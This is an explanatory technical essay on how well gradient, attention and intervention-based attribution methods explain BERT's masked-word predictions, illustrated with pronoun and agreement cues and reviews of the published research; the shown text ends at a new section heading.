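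The softmax over BERT's vocabulary also saturates, but if "she" and "he" are the only plausible candidates, this shrinks every input word's gradient by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking goes wrong when one word's influence has levelled off inside the network and another's has not. Attention can cause this, because once a head gives "woman" 99% of its weight, a better match between the blank and "woman" can raise that weight by at most one percentage point.

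### Redundant cues

A different function describes two cues that each suffice on their own:

f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The score is 1 if either cue is present and 0 if both are absent. When both are present (a = b = 1), the slope with respect to a is 1 − b = 0, and the slope with respect to b is also 0. Leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time and measures the change, also gives each cue a 0, because the other cue keeps the score at 1. Yet removing both cues lowers the score to 0. This happens with "woman" and "her" in the earlier sentence, and it is common in ordinary text, such as biographies that indicate a person's gender several times.

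Integrated Gradients increases both cues together from (0, 0). At a fraction α of the way along the path, the slope for each cue is 1 − α. This slope averages 0.5 over the path, so each cue receives a score of 0.5. The scores correctly add up to the total change in output, but a score of 0.5 doesn't predict the effect of removing one cue.

SmoothGrad does not help here at any noise level. If noise changes b to 1 + ε, the slope for a becomes −ε, which averages to zero across the noisy samples. Taking absolute values or norms before averaging would give each cue a score of about 0.8 times the noise level, so doubling the noise would double the scores.

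*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of redundancy, created by attention, called attention self-repair. Suppose a head at the blank gives weights of 0.49 to "woman", 0.49 to "her" and 0.02 to "tired". "Woman" and "her" have the value 1, which stands for "female", and "tired" has the value 0, so the head's output is 0.98. If the head is blocked from attending to "woman", the softmax redistributes that weight over the other two words. "Her" then gets 0.49/0.51 = 0.96, so the output only falls to 0.96. If both "woman" and "her" are blocked, "tired" gets all the weight and the output falls to 0.

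Edin and colleagues derive what this does to the gradient. Let s_k be the attention weight on word k and g_k the rate at which the final score rises with that weight. The slope with respect to the attention score of word j, the number that enters the softmax, is

s_j × Σ s_k (g_j − g_k)

where the sum runs over the other words. "Woman" and "her" have the same g, so their term vanishes and only the small term for "tired" remains. If the final score is simply the head's output, the slope is 0.49 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.0098, although the two words together account for 0.98. "Woman" still receives some gradient through the value it passes on, since the head copies 49% of it. The gradient misses most of what "woman" does by attracting attention.

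Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input to the left-to-right models they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 occurrences per input, depending on the model and dataset. BERT uses the same softmax, so self-repair can occur there too, but they did not measure how often it does.

### Noisy embeddings that match no word

In the saturation example, a single number represented the cue, and noise of size 1 moved it a third of the way to zero. The base version of BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so moving a word that far with noise is much more disruptive. Noise with standard deviation σ in each component has a total length of about √768 × σ, or 28σ, but it typically moves the embedding by only σ along any one line, such as the one from "woman" to [MASK]. To move "woman" a third of the way to [MASK], the noise would have to be about nine times as long as the distance between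 them. If that distance is similar to the length of the embedding, the word makes up only about a tenth of the noisy vector's length. BERT rescales the vector to its usual size before the first layer, so that layer receives mostly noise at every position in the sentence.

Noise strong enough to escape saturation may make the words unrecognisable. This is a geometric argument rather than a measurement of BERT, and a real network might leave a flat region in some other direction. The random tokens in BERT's training also don't prepare it for noisy embeddings, because each one is a real vocabulary entry with its own learned embedding.

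One could train the model on noisy inputs so that they resemble its training data. Smilkov and colleagues found that training image classifiers with noise also made their maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most visually coherent maps. But training with noise produces a different model, so its maps do not explain the original one, and a coherent map may not be faithful.

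It is also unclear how much noise there is to remove in text models. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, report pronounced noise in the attributions for vision transformers but no visible noise in those for large language models. They also report that neither SmoothGrad nor Integrated Gradients successfully denoised the gradients of large transformers. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, left both methods out of their comparison, partly because each adds settings that users cannot tune without already knowing the right answer.

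### Attention and layer normalisation

Gradient × input estimates a word's contribution well if the model is close to linear. Two standard parts of a transformer are not close to linear, and *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies them as the main reasons gradient explanations of these models are unreliable.

To compute an attention score, a head turns one vector into a query and another into a key, both derived from the same input, and multiplies the two. Edin and colleagues give an example with single numbers. An input of 3 becomes a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so gradient × input is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the actual change, because it counts the product once through the query and once through the key.

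The same thing happens when the head multiplies attention weights by the content of the words, since each word influences both. Ali and colleagues show that the gradient × input scores going into a head therefore generally do not add up to the scores coming out of it. Some heads then count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

Layer normalisation causes the opposite problem. It is the rescaling step that BERT applies before its first layer and again twice in every layer. A simplified version just divides a vector by its length. Suppose that the cue contributes 3 to one component of a vector, a filler word contributes 1 to another, and the score is the first component after rescaling:

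f = c / √(c² + d²) = 3 / √10 = 0.949

Removing the cue lowers the score to 0, while removing the filler raises it slightly, to 1. Gradient × input assigns 0.095 to the cue and −0.095 to the filler. The cue's attribution is only a tenth of its real effect, and the filler appears to matter just as much in the opposite direction. The cue's attribution is small because increasing the cue also increases the divisor, which cancels most of the gain.

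The two scores always cancel in this example, for the same reason that gradient × input is practically zero on BERT's full input vector. For actual layer normalisation, Ali and colleagues derive

sum of scores before = (1 − V / (V + ε)) × sum of scores after

where V is the variance of the vector and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With V = 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the total gets through. They call this relevance collapse.

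### Modified backward rules

Several groups have proposed changing how the gradient passes backwards through these parts without changing the model's predictions. Most of this work belongs to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer, working back to the words.

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. A programmer only has to detach these quantities from the gradient computation and run ordinary gradient × input. In the normalisation example, the divisor stays at √10, so the cue gets 3/√10 = 0.949, exactly how much the output would fall if the cue were removed. The filler gets zero, which misses its small real effect of −0.051.

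Holding attention weights constant has a larger drawback. If "said" conveys nothing about gender but helps the blank attend to "woman", it gets no credit for doing so. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, therefore passes scores back through the weights as well. Where the model multiplies two quantities, each gets half of the score. In the example with 180, the query and the key get 90 each, and the input gets both halves, which restores the correct total. For the softmax, AttnLRP uses gradient × input and treats the remainder as a bias that belongs to no word. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax over N zeros still gives each position a weight of 1/N, so some of its output does not come from the input.

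Splitting scores in half at each multiplication makes them depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program first multiplies 2 by 3, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers the result by 24 either way, so the scores partly reflect how the code is written. In a standard transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so the paper demonstrates the problem in a small image model without a softmax. The scores from two equivalent versions of that model had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1.

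You and colleagues also compared the rules with leave-one-out, which removes words one at a time, on BERT sentiment classifiers. On short film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for the rule of Ali and colleagues, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On longer reviews, the two modified rules were nearly tied at 0.26 and 0.25. A low correlation does not show that a method is wrong, because leave-one-out itself gives redundant cues a score of zero. But Integrated Gradients agrees too little with leave-one-out to serve as a substitute that needs less computation on these classifiers.

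Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), freezes the divisor in layer normalisation, as Ali and colleagues do, and halves gradients at multiplications. To counter self-repair, it also recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which evens out the attention weights. At their temperature of 2, the weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092. The slope for "woman" then rises from 0.0098 to about 0.042, leaving aside a constant factor. This is still far below the joint effect of 0.98, but the cancellation is less complete.

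GIM approximates what would happen if all the competing attention scores changed together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always the right question, since someone who wants to know what happens when only "woman" disappears should get an answer near zero if the model can use "her" instead. They also call the halving an oversimplification, because part of a vector may feed mainly into the query or mainly into the key. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP rules for transformers ignore the encoding of word positions, so their scores still do not add up properly.

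The modified rules have generally beaten plain gradients in their developers' tests, but none of those tests had BERT fill in a blank. Ali and colleagues used classifiers for their text experiments, and Edin and colleagues used left-to-right models. The language models that Achtibat and colleagues tested were LLaMA 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5, none of which is a masked language model like BERT.

### Large gradients on added masks

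Diffusion language models are a closer case to masked word prediction. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026, first released in November 2025) examined two families of these models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). Each prompt contained 50 solved multiple-choice questions. Ten illustrated the rule needed for the test question, and 40 followed a different rule. One task was to choose the adjective from three words. The answer was a single token at a masked position, and the researchers appended more masks that had no bearing on it.

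They then computed the L2 norm of the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to each input embedding. With 50 added masks, the masks had much larger gradients than the actual text in all four models:

| Model | Average gradient on added masks | Average gradient on other tokens | Drop in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-Base | 0.282 | 0.005 | 6 |
| Dream-Instruct | 0.144 | 0.018 | 8 |
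| LLaDA-Base | 0.234 | 0.005 | up to 23 |
| LLaDA-Instruct | 0.220 | 0.017 | up to 27 |

Dream-Base had the largest gradients on the masks, more than 50 times those on other tokens, yet its accuracy fell the least. The Dream figures are for about 20 added masks. For LLaDA, the drop was specific to masks, since adding full stops instead lowered accuracy by only 3 and 10 points. For Dream, masks and full stops had similar effects. Piskorz and colleagues concluded that the Dream models' gradients do not fully reflect how the masks affect performance.

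The two results are compatible because the gradient measures sensitivity to a small change in the input, while the accuracy test compares prompts with and without the masks. A logit can also change a lot without changing which answer scores highest. But someone who saw only the gradients would have expected the masks to reduce Dream-Base's accuracy at least as much as LLaDA-Base's.

The gradients also did not match the models' accuracy across positions in the prompt. Both model families answered best when the useful examples came right before the question, and their accuracy fell steadily as the examples moved further away. The gradients formed a U shape, with high values both at the beginning of the prompt and near the question. The two set-ups were not identical, because the gradient experiment mixed useful and useless examples at random. Still, a large gradient on an early example did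 not mean that the models used the information there well.

### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Since Integrated Gradients handles both saturation and redundancy better than a plain gradient, one might conclude that a method whose scores add up correctly is safer. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such methods have a serious weakness of their own. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

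- It is complete in the sense already described for Integrated Gradients (with several baselines, their average output takes the place of f(b)).
- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others.

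The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes somewhat around its present value. The user picks two possible behaviours, for instance that the score rises with the feature or that it does not react, and has to tell them apart from the attribution alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's success rates on the two behaviours, each taken for the least favourable model. For any pair of behaviours and any way of reading the attribution,

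specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each. Without knowing more about the model, the user has no guarantee of doing better than chance.

The proof uses completeness, which ties the scores to the distance between baseline and input, most of which lies outside the neighbourhood in question. In the saturation example, Integrated Gradients gives the cue 0.995, but raising the cue from 3 to 3.1 adds less than 0.001 to the model's output. If a straight line of slope 0.332 replaces tanh(x₁), the cue still gets 0.995, but the same increase adds 0.033. The attributions are identical even though the first model has levelled off at the input and the second is still rising. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a pair with identical attributions for any two behaviours near the input,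 including rising and falling.

The theorem assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions of this kind, which holds for neural networks of reasonable size. It also assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It therefore does not directly cover replacing a word with the baseline itself, although the redundancy example shows that Integrated Gradients can get that wrong too. The theorem also does not prove that Integrated Gradients fails on a particular trained BERT, which may behave more regularly than the worst models in its class.

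The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered inputs), because none of them is complete in general. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether a small enough change to the input affects the score. In the saturation example, the gradient ranks the cue too low because it correctly shows that such a change barely affects the score.

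In experiments on trained networks, Integrated Gradients and SHAP almost always performed close to chance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method clearly beat guessing on images, and none of the experiments used text.

Methods that learn their scores for a specific purpose also fall outside the theorem. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a mask that ranks parts of a language model by how much they are needed to keep loss low on a chosen task. Only the order matters, so the scores do not have to sum to a particular value, but the user has to specify what counts as success before training.

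None of the failures above requires bad intent, but a developer can also train a model deliberately so that its gradients mislead.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the inputs needed to answer it. This can take many evaluations when features are continuous. In one of their examples, checking whether a model reacts to small changes in ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Questions about words often require far fewer, since replacing "woman" with "man" takes only one more forward pass.

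## Attending to a cue word and using it

Running BERT on a sentence with "woman" and again with "man" shows whether the cue word changes the prediction, but not how the information travels to the blank. A large attention weight on "woman" does not establish that BERT used the word, because information from "woman" also has to reach the vector at the masked position and change the prediction. Many people use attention weights to trace the information because BERT computes them anyway and they come as one positive number per word.

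Each of these facts needs its own measurement. One can read the attention weight directly from the model. To test whether information from "woman" reaches the blank, one can change what "woman" passes on and measure how much the vector at the blank changes. To test whether that information matters, one has to measure how much the same change affects the contrastive score.

An invented example with a single attention head in the last layer shows how the three can differ. The head sums the tokens' value vectors (the content it copies), weighted by attention. In this example, BERT adds the sum directly to the final vector at the blank, and the vectors for the two pronouns differ by w(she) − w(he) = (5, 0).

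| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Effect on "she" minus "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.6 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.06) | 0 |
| "woman" | 0.2 | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 2 |
| "tired" | 0.2 | (0, 6) | (0, 1.2) | 0 |

[SEP] gets 60% of the attention but contributes almost nothing, because its value vector is tiny. "Tired" moves the vector at the blank three times as far as "woman" does, but in a direction along which the two pronouns do not differ, so it does not affect the choice between them. Only "woman" affects that choice, and it gets a third as much attention as [SEP].

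A cue can also change the prediction when the blank gives it almost no attention weight, because the blank can get the cue's information through another word, such as "said".

### BERT's attention to [SEP]

The large weight on [SEP] in the example is realistic. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark et al., 2019) recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads in BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to [SEP]. Most passages had 128 tokens, two of them [SEP], so evenly spread attention would have given [SEP] less than 2%. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS] instead, and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas.

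One possible explanation is that [SEP] collects information about the whole passage for other positions to use. Clark and colleagues doubted this because [SEP] would have to attend broadly to collect anything, but more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP]. They proposed that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing relevant to copy. Attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

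To test this idea, they computed the gradient of BERT's masked-word loss with respect to each attention weight. Attention to [SEP] becomes high in layer 5, and from that layer onwards the gradients for attention to [SEP] are very small. Slightly more or less attention to [SEP] would therefore barely change BERT's output.

This gradient treats each attention weight as independent, but the softmax makes the weights sum to 1. Removing [SEP] from the invented example and letting the softmax redistribute its weight raises the weight on "woman" from 0.2 to 0.5 and its effect on the contrastive score from 2 to 5. The gradients show that the content of [SEP] hardly matters, but the amount of attention it receives can still matter a lot because it reduces the weight on everything else the head copies.

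A heat map of attention weights would rank [SEP] first in layers where its content contributes little. Leaving special tokens out of the map only partly solves this, since punctuation attracts attention too.

Some heads attend to the words a linguist would choose. Clark and colleagues found a head in layer 5 that links a pronoun to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 64% of the time, compared with 29% for always picking the nearest mention and 70% for a simple rule-based system. But the pronoun was visible in these texts, so the head could match "she" with "woman", which it couldn't do if the pronoun were masked. The figures also don't show whether the head's output affects any prediction.

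### The dispute over attention as explanation

Most of the debate about whether attention explains predictions concerns older models, in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model computes its answer from that average.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported that the attention weights in such models disagree with other measures of importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient and compared the two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the average ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the recurrent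 network mixes information between words before the attention layer, so that a weight on the position of "woman" is no longer a weight on the word itself. BERT mixes information between words in every layer, so it should have the same problem.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed much of Jain and Wallace's paper but found this part convincing. Jain and Wallace cautioned that gradients are not the ground truth, and that an arbitrary order among unimportant words may lower τ. But such noise should have affected all the comparisons, and gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

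The more contested experiment in "Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) changed a trained model's attention weights and kept everything else fixed. When Jain and Wallace moved the attention from "waste" to "was" in a negative film review, the model's score stayed at 0.01, where 0 is the most negative. They argued that if two such different sets of attention weights give the same prediction, presenting either as the reason for it is misleading.

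Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no trained model had produced the altered attention weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for these weights separately for each text, although the attention layer learns its weights together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to reproduce the original predictions while attending to other words. On four datasets, these models had clearly different attention from the original models, but their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, were within 0.01 of the originals. Jain and Wallace's criticism still applied, but less strongly, because searching separately for each text had considerably exaggerated how much attention can change without changing the predictions.

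Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a heat map offers one explanation among several, so finding another does not refute it. This works as a defence of plausible explanations. A faithful explanation, however, has to show which words this particular model relied on, and they accepted that their results should make anyone looking for one hesitate.

They also replied that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. Forcing equal weights on all words lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 for recognising diabetes in hospital notes. Where equal weights work just as well, tests that rearrange the weights provide little evidence about models that need attention.

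For positive evidence, they gave the recurrent model's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with those weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitator. The original weights evidently pick out words that are informative about the label, but the second model's ability to use these words does not show that the first model relied on them.

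Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. In document classifiers, they set the highest weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. The predicted class stayed the same for more than 84% of documents on all four datasets. As they noted, redundant cues explain part of this, since any one of several sentences may be enough to identify a question about sport.

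Redundancy explains Serrano and Smith's other result less well. They removed items one after another until the predicted class changed, and compared different orders of removal. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between neighbouring items before applying attention, more than half of the documents needed fewer removals when items were ordered by the gradient with respect to the attention weights than when they were ordered by the weights. Ranking by attention weight therefore often missed a smaller set of items that was enough to change the prediction. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

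In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) question why a developer would use attention to find out which input words mattered. Attention weights describe one point in the computation, while gradients and similar methods cover the whole path from the embeddings to the output. They say that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass, in response to the usual argument that attention is convenient. They also cite a method by Pruthi and colleagues that trains models to give certain words little attention while still relying on them.

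Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that some attribution methods are unreliable and that one score per word can hardly explain a deep network in full. They also thought the role of attention inside a network was well worth studying. Other researchers have tried to make attention more faithful. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists sparser attention and new training objectives among the attempts, but these require training a different model, so they do not explain an existing BERT.

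*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides relied mainly on experiments. None of the experiments described here used a masked language model, and most used classifiers with a single attention layer. They give a reason to check BERT's attention weights against other evidence, but they don't measure how poorly those weights explain its predictions.

### Measuring what reaches the blank

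Context mixing is how much other tokens contribute to a token's representation. Attention rollout estimates it from attention weights alone, including indirect routes through other tokens. It assumes that half of each new vector comes from the token's own old vector and half from attention, then multiplies the resulting weights across layers. Suppose the blank attends to "said" with a weight of 0.4 in layer 2, and "said" attends to "woman" with a weight of 0.5 in layer 1. Halving these weights gives 0.2 and 0.25, so the route through "said" adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the score of "woman".

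Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues call the equal split unjustified in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). Rollout also counts a large attention weight on [SEP] in full, even when [SEP] contributes little. A method by Kobayashi and colleagues, often called Attention-Norm, corrects this by measuring the length of the attention-weighted value vector. In the invented example, this moves [SEP] from first place to last. Attention-Norm still leaves out the feed-forward update, which can change a token's vector considerably.

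Mohebbi and colleagues proposed Value Zeroing, which covers the whole layer. To find out how much "woman" contributes to the blank in a given layer, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the sentence through BERT and record the vector at the masked position after that layer.
2. Run the layer again on the same inputs, with the value vector of "woman" set to zero in every head.
3. Record the new vector at the masked position, after the feed-forward update and normalisation.
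4. Compute the cosine distance between the two vectors, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.
5. Repeat this for every token and divide each distance by the sum of all of them.

The attention weights stay the same throughout because they do not depend on the value vectors in that layer. Deleting the input vector of "woman" would change the weights, making it unclear whether the vector at the blank changed because the content of "woman" was missing or because attention had shifted to other words.

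Value Zeroing measures how far the vector moves, but not whether the movement favours "she" or "he". In the invented example, if the blank's own vector is (1, 1) and we leave out normalisation and the feed-forward update, "tired" gets 87% of the total, "woman" 12% and [SEP] 0.1%. These shares correctly describe what reached the blank, but anyone using them to explain the pronoun would wrongly pick "tired".

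Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on masked word prediction. They collected 4,276 sentences in which one context word determines which of two candidates is grammatical, and used half for fine-tuning and half for testing. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the cue word "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, and 99% after fine-tuning. It could hardly have done this without using the cues.

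In BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, Value Zeroing gave the cue words a larger share of the total score than the other context-mixing methods did. Raw attention gave them a smaller share than random scores would have. Gradient-based scores highlighted them only in the early layers.

Two further tests measured more than whether a method highlighted the expected word. For the first, Mohebbi and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the vector at the blank whether the sentence calls for a singular or a plural. They then checked whether a method gave the cue words higher scores in the layers where the probes did better. For the second, they replaced one word at a time with [UNK], BERT's token for unknown words, and compared each method's scores with the resulting drop in the probability of the correct candidate. The table shows the rank correlations for BERT before and after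 fine-tuning.

| Score | With probes, across layers | With the effect of replacing words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 / −0.02 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| Raw attention | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Attention-Norm | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Three gradient-based methods | −0.97 to −0.86 / −1.00 to −0.77 | 0.07 to 0.11 / 0.16 to 0.21 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

The gradient-based methods Mohebbi and colleagues tested were gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. They did not test SmoothGrad. In the replacement test, they took the gradient-based scores at the input embeddings and combined the other methods' scores across layers with rollout.

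The strongly negative correlations with the probes are weaker evidence against gradients than they seem. In the upper layers, the blank's vector already contains the information about number, so the probes do well there. For the same reason, the vector at "pictures" has little further effect on the prediction. After the last layer its gradient is exactly zero, because BERT computes the prediction from the blank's vector alone. A model that picks up the cue early should therefore have gradient scores that fall from layer to layer. Mohebbi and colleagues reasonably concluded that gradients are unsuitable for comparing layers, but this result is not evidence against a gradient taken at the input.

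Only the replacement test bears on input attributions for masked words. In that test, the gradient-based methods scored higher than raw attention but lower than Value Zeroing, and no method scored above 0.31. The comparison may understate what gradients can do, because Mohebbi and colleagues computed them for the correct word alone, while the test measured the choice between two candidates. The contrastive score would have been the natural target for that test.

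They also show one sentence in detail, "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus". Replacing "pictures" lowered the fine-tuned model's probability for the correct verb by 0.99. Value Zeroing highlighted "pictures", while the gradient-based methods tended to highlight the distractor "hat" and the attention-based methods tended to highlight [CLS].

### Which of several cues a model uses

These test sentences contain one decisive cue each, but ordinary text often contains several. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi, 2024) studies this case using Wikipedia biographies from the WikiBio dataset. One biography introduces Ron Masak as an American actor, continues with "He began as a stage performer" and ends by saying that much of "his work" was in the theatre. The word to predict is the last pronoun, "his", and the four cues are "Ron",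 "Masak", "actor" and "He".

For BERT, they replaced the last pronoun with [MASK]. For GPT-2, which reads from left to right, they cut the text off just before it. They sorted the biographies by the number of cues, from two to six, with 287 test texts for each number, and analysed only the texts where the model predicted the right pronoun. BERT was right on 86.6% of the texts and GPT-2 on 66.7%. Fine-tuning on the choice of pronoun raised these figures to 97.8% and 77.9%.

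Value Zeroing showed that, from the middle layers onwards, the vector at BERT's blank drew mostly on the first cue and, before fine-tuning, also on the second. It showed that GPT-2 drew mostly on the last cues. The first cue in a biography is usually a first name, so BERT might have relied on it because it was a name. To check, Amirzadeh and colleagues deleted the last name and replaced the first name with "he" or "she". BERT still relied mostly on the first cue, which suggests that the cue's position matters more than whether it is a name.

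They then tested whether the cues affect the prediction, using a method called value patching. It starts with a second version of the text in which every cue has the opposite gender, such as "Amy Willinsky is an American actress. She began...". The replacement names have as many tokens as the originals, so that all positions line up. The test then takes these steps:

1. Run the altered text through the model and store the value vectors of all tokens in all layers.
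2. Run the original text and record the probability p of the correct pronoun.
3. Run the original text again, but replace the value vector of one token in one layer with the stored one, and record the new probability p′.
4. Take p − p′ as the token's score in that layer, and repeat for the other tokens and layers.

If the model relies on "Ron", the value vector from "Amy" should make "his" less likely. As in Value Zeroing, the attention weights in the patched layer do not change. But value patching measures the effect on the prediction, while Value Zeroing measures the effect on the vector at the blank. The two largely agreed:

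| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | first cues | last cues |
| Value patching | first cue | later cues, except in texts with two |
| Attention-Norm | agrees with Value Zeroing | not available |
| Raw attention | no pattern | no pattern |
| Attention rollout | no pattern | no pattern |

The exception for GPT-2 arises because, when a text has only two cues, they are usually the first and last name, and a last name gives no information about gender unless the model has memorised the person.

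The BERT result matters to anyone who judges heat maps by eye. Many readers would expect "his" in the example to depend on the nearby "He", so a gradient map that highlighted "He" would look right, but it would go against the average pattern that value patching found in BERT. Amirzadeh and colleagues did not compute gradient attributions, so it is unknown how often these would agree with the patching scores. Their results are also averages, and in one of their own examples GPT-2 drew on the first cue as well as the last.

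The two methods agree, but they are somewhat less independent than they seem because both intervene on value vectors in a single layer. Both can also underestimate the importance of a redundant cue, because they leave intact the other cues and any information the patched cue passed on in other layers.

Another weakness of value patching is that it measures a difference in probability. If "his" and "her" are the only candidates, lowering the lead of "his" from 6 logits to 4 reduces its probability by less than 0.02, while lowering it from 1 to −1 reduces it by 0.46. Both changes are 2 logits, so the contrastive score would count them equally. Because Amirzadeh and colleagues use probabilities, their averages depend more on texts in which the model was unsure.

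### Cues that do not get through

An explicit cue may also have very little effect on another word's representation. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, studied sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") in a Dutch BERT model that they trained from scratch. They first fitted a linear boundary between the final-layer vectors of clearly male and clearly female words, such as "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen). The boundary classified about 92% of these words correctly. They then checked which side of the boundary the profession noun fell on in more than 5,000 short sentences.

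Many Dutch professions have an unmarked form for everyone, such as "directeur", as well as a female form, such as "directrice". With a female subject and the unmarked form of a stereotypically male profession, only 9% of the nouns fell on the female side. With the female form, 83% did. The figures for male subjects make it possible to compare the same kinds of unmarked noun:

| Unmarked profession noun | On the female side, male subject | On the female side, female subject |
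|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 7% | 9% |
| Stereotypically female | 60% | 60% |

Changing the subject's gender thus made almost no difference to which side the nouns fell on. Klein and colleagues counted only which side each noun was on, so some nouns may still have moved towards the female side without crossing the boundary. They also trained the model on about 26 million words, less than a hundredth of the 3.3 billion tokens used to train the original BERT, so a larger model might integrate the subject better.

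Klein and colleagues measured representations in sentences with no masked words, and they limit their conclusions accordingly. The model's final vector at "loodgieter" mainly has to support predicting "loodgieter", and the subject's gender helps little with that. If a later pronoun were masked, the model could get the gender directly from "Zij" rather than through the noun. The study therefore does not show that this BERT would choose the wrong pronoun.

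In translation, ignoring a cue produces a visible error. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, tested three English–Italian translation models on pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the librarian has to become "la bibliotecaria", and with "he" it has to become "il bibliotecario". They counted a pair as correct only if the model got both versions right:

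| Model | Gender correct in single sentences | Both sentences of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.12% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.24% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 38.45% |

The single-sentence figures come from a larger set of sentences. A model that always chose the stereotypical gender would get half of the paired sentences right without using the pronoun, but it would get no pair right. Most of the correct pairs involved professions that people associate with women, so "he" could override a female stereotype more easily than "she" could override a male one. None of the models produced a feminine form for a mechanic referred to as "she".

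Manna and colleagues also measured how much attention the profession noun gave to the pronoun in the part of each model that reads the English sentence. In a few attention heads, it was clearly more than the roughly 8% expected if attention were spread evenly. They warn that this does not establish a causal link with the translation. They looked only at pairs that the models had translated correctly, so their results don't show whether the same heads attend to "she" just as strongly when the translation does not reflect it.

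## Testing on sentences with a known grammatical cue

In "The keys to the cabinet [MASK] on the table", the verb must agree with "keys", so we know before looking at a model which word should decide between "are" and "is". An attribution method passes this item if it scores "keys" above the distractor "cabinet". The test needs no human judges and works on thousands of sentences. Its weakness is that a model can choose "are" for some other reason.

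### Building the sentences

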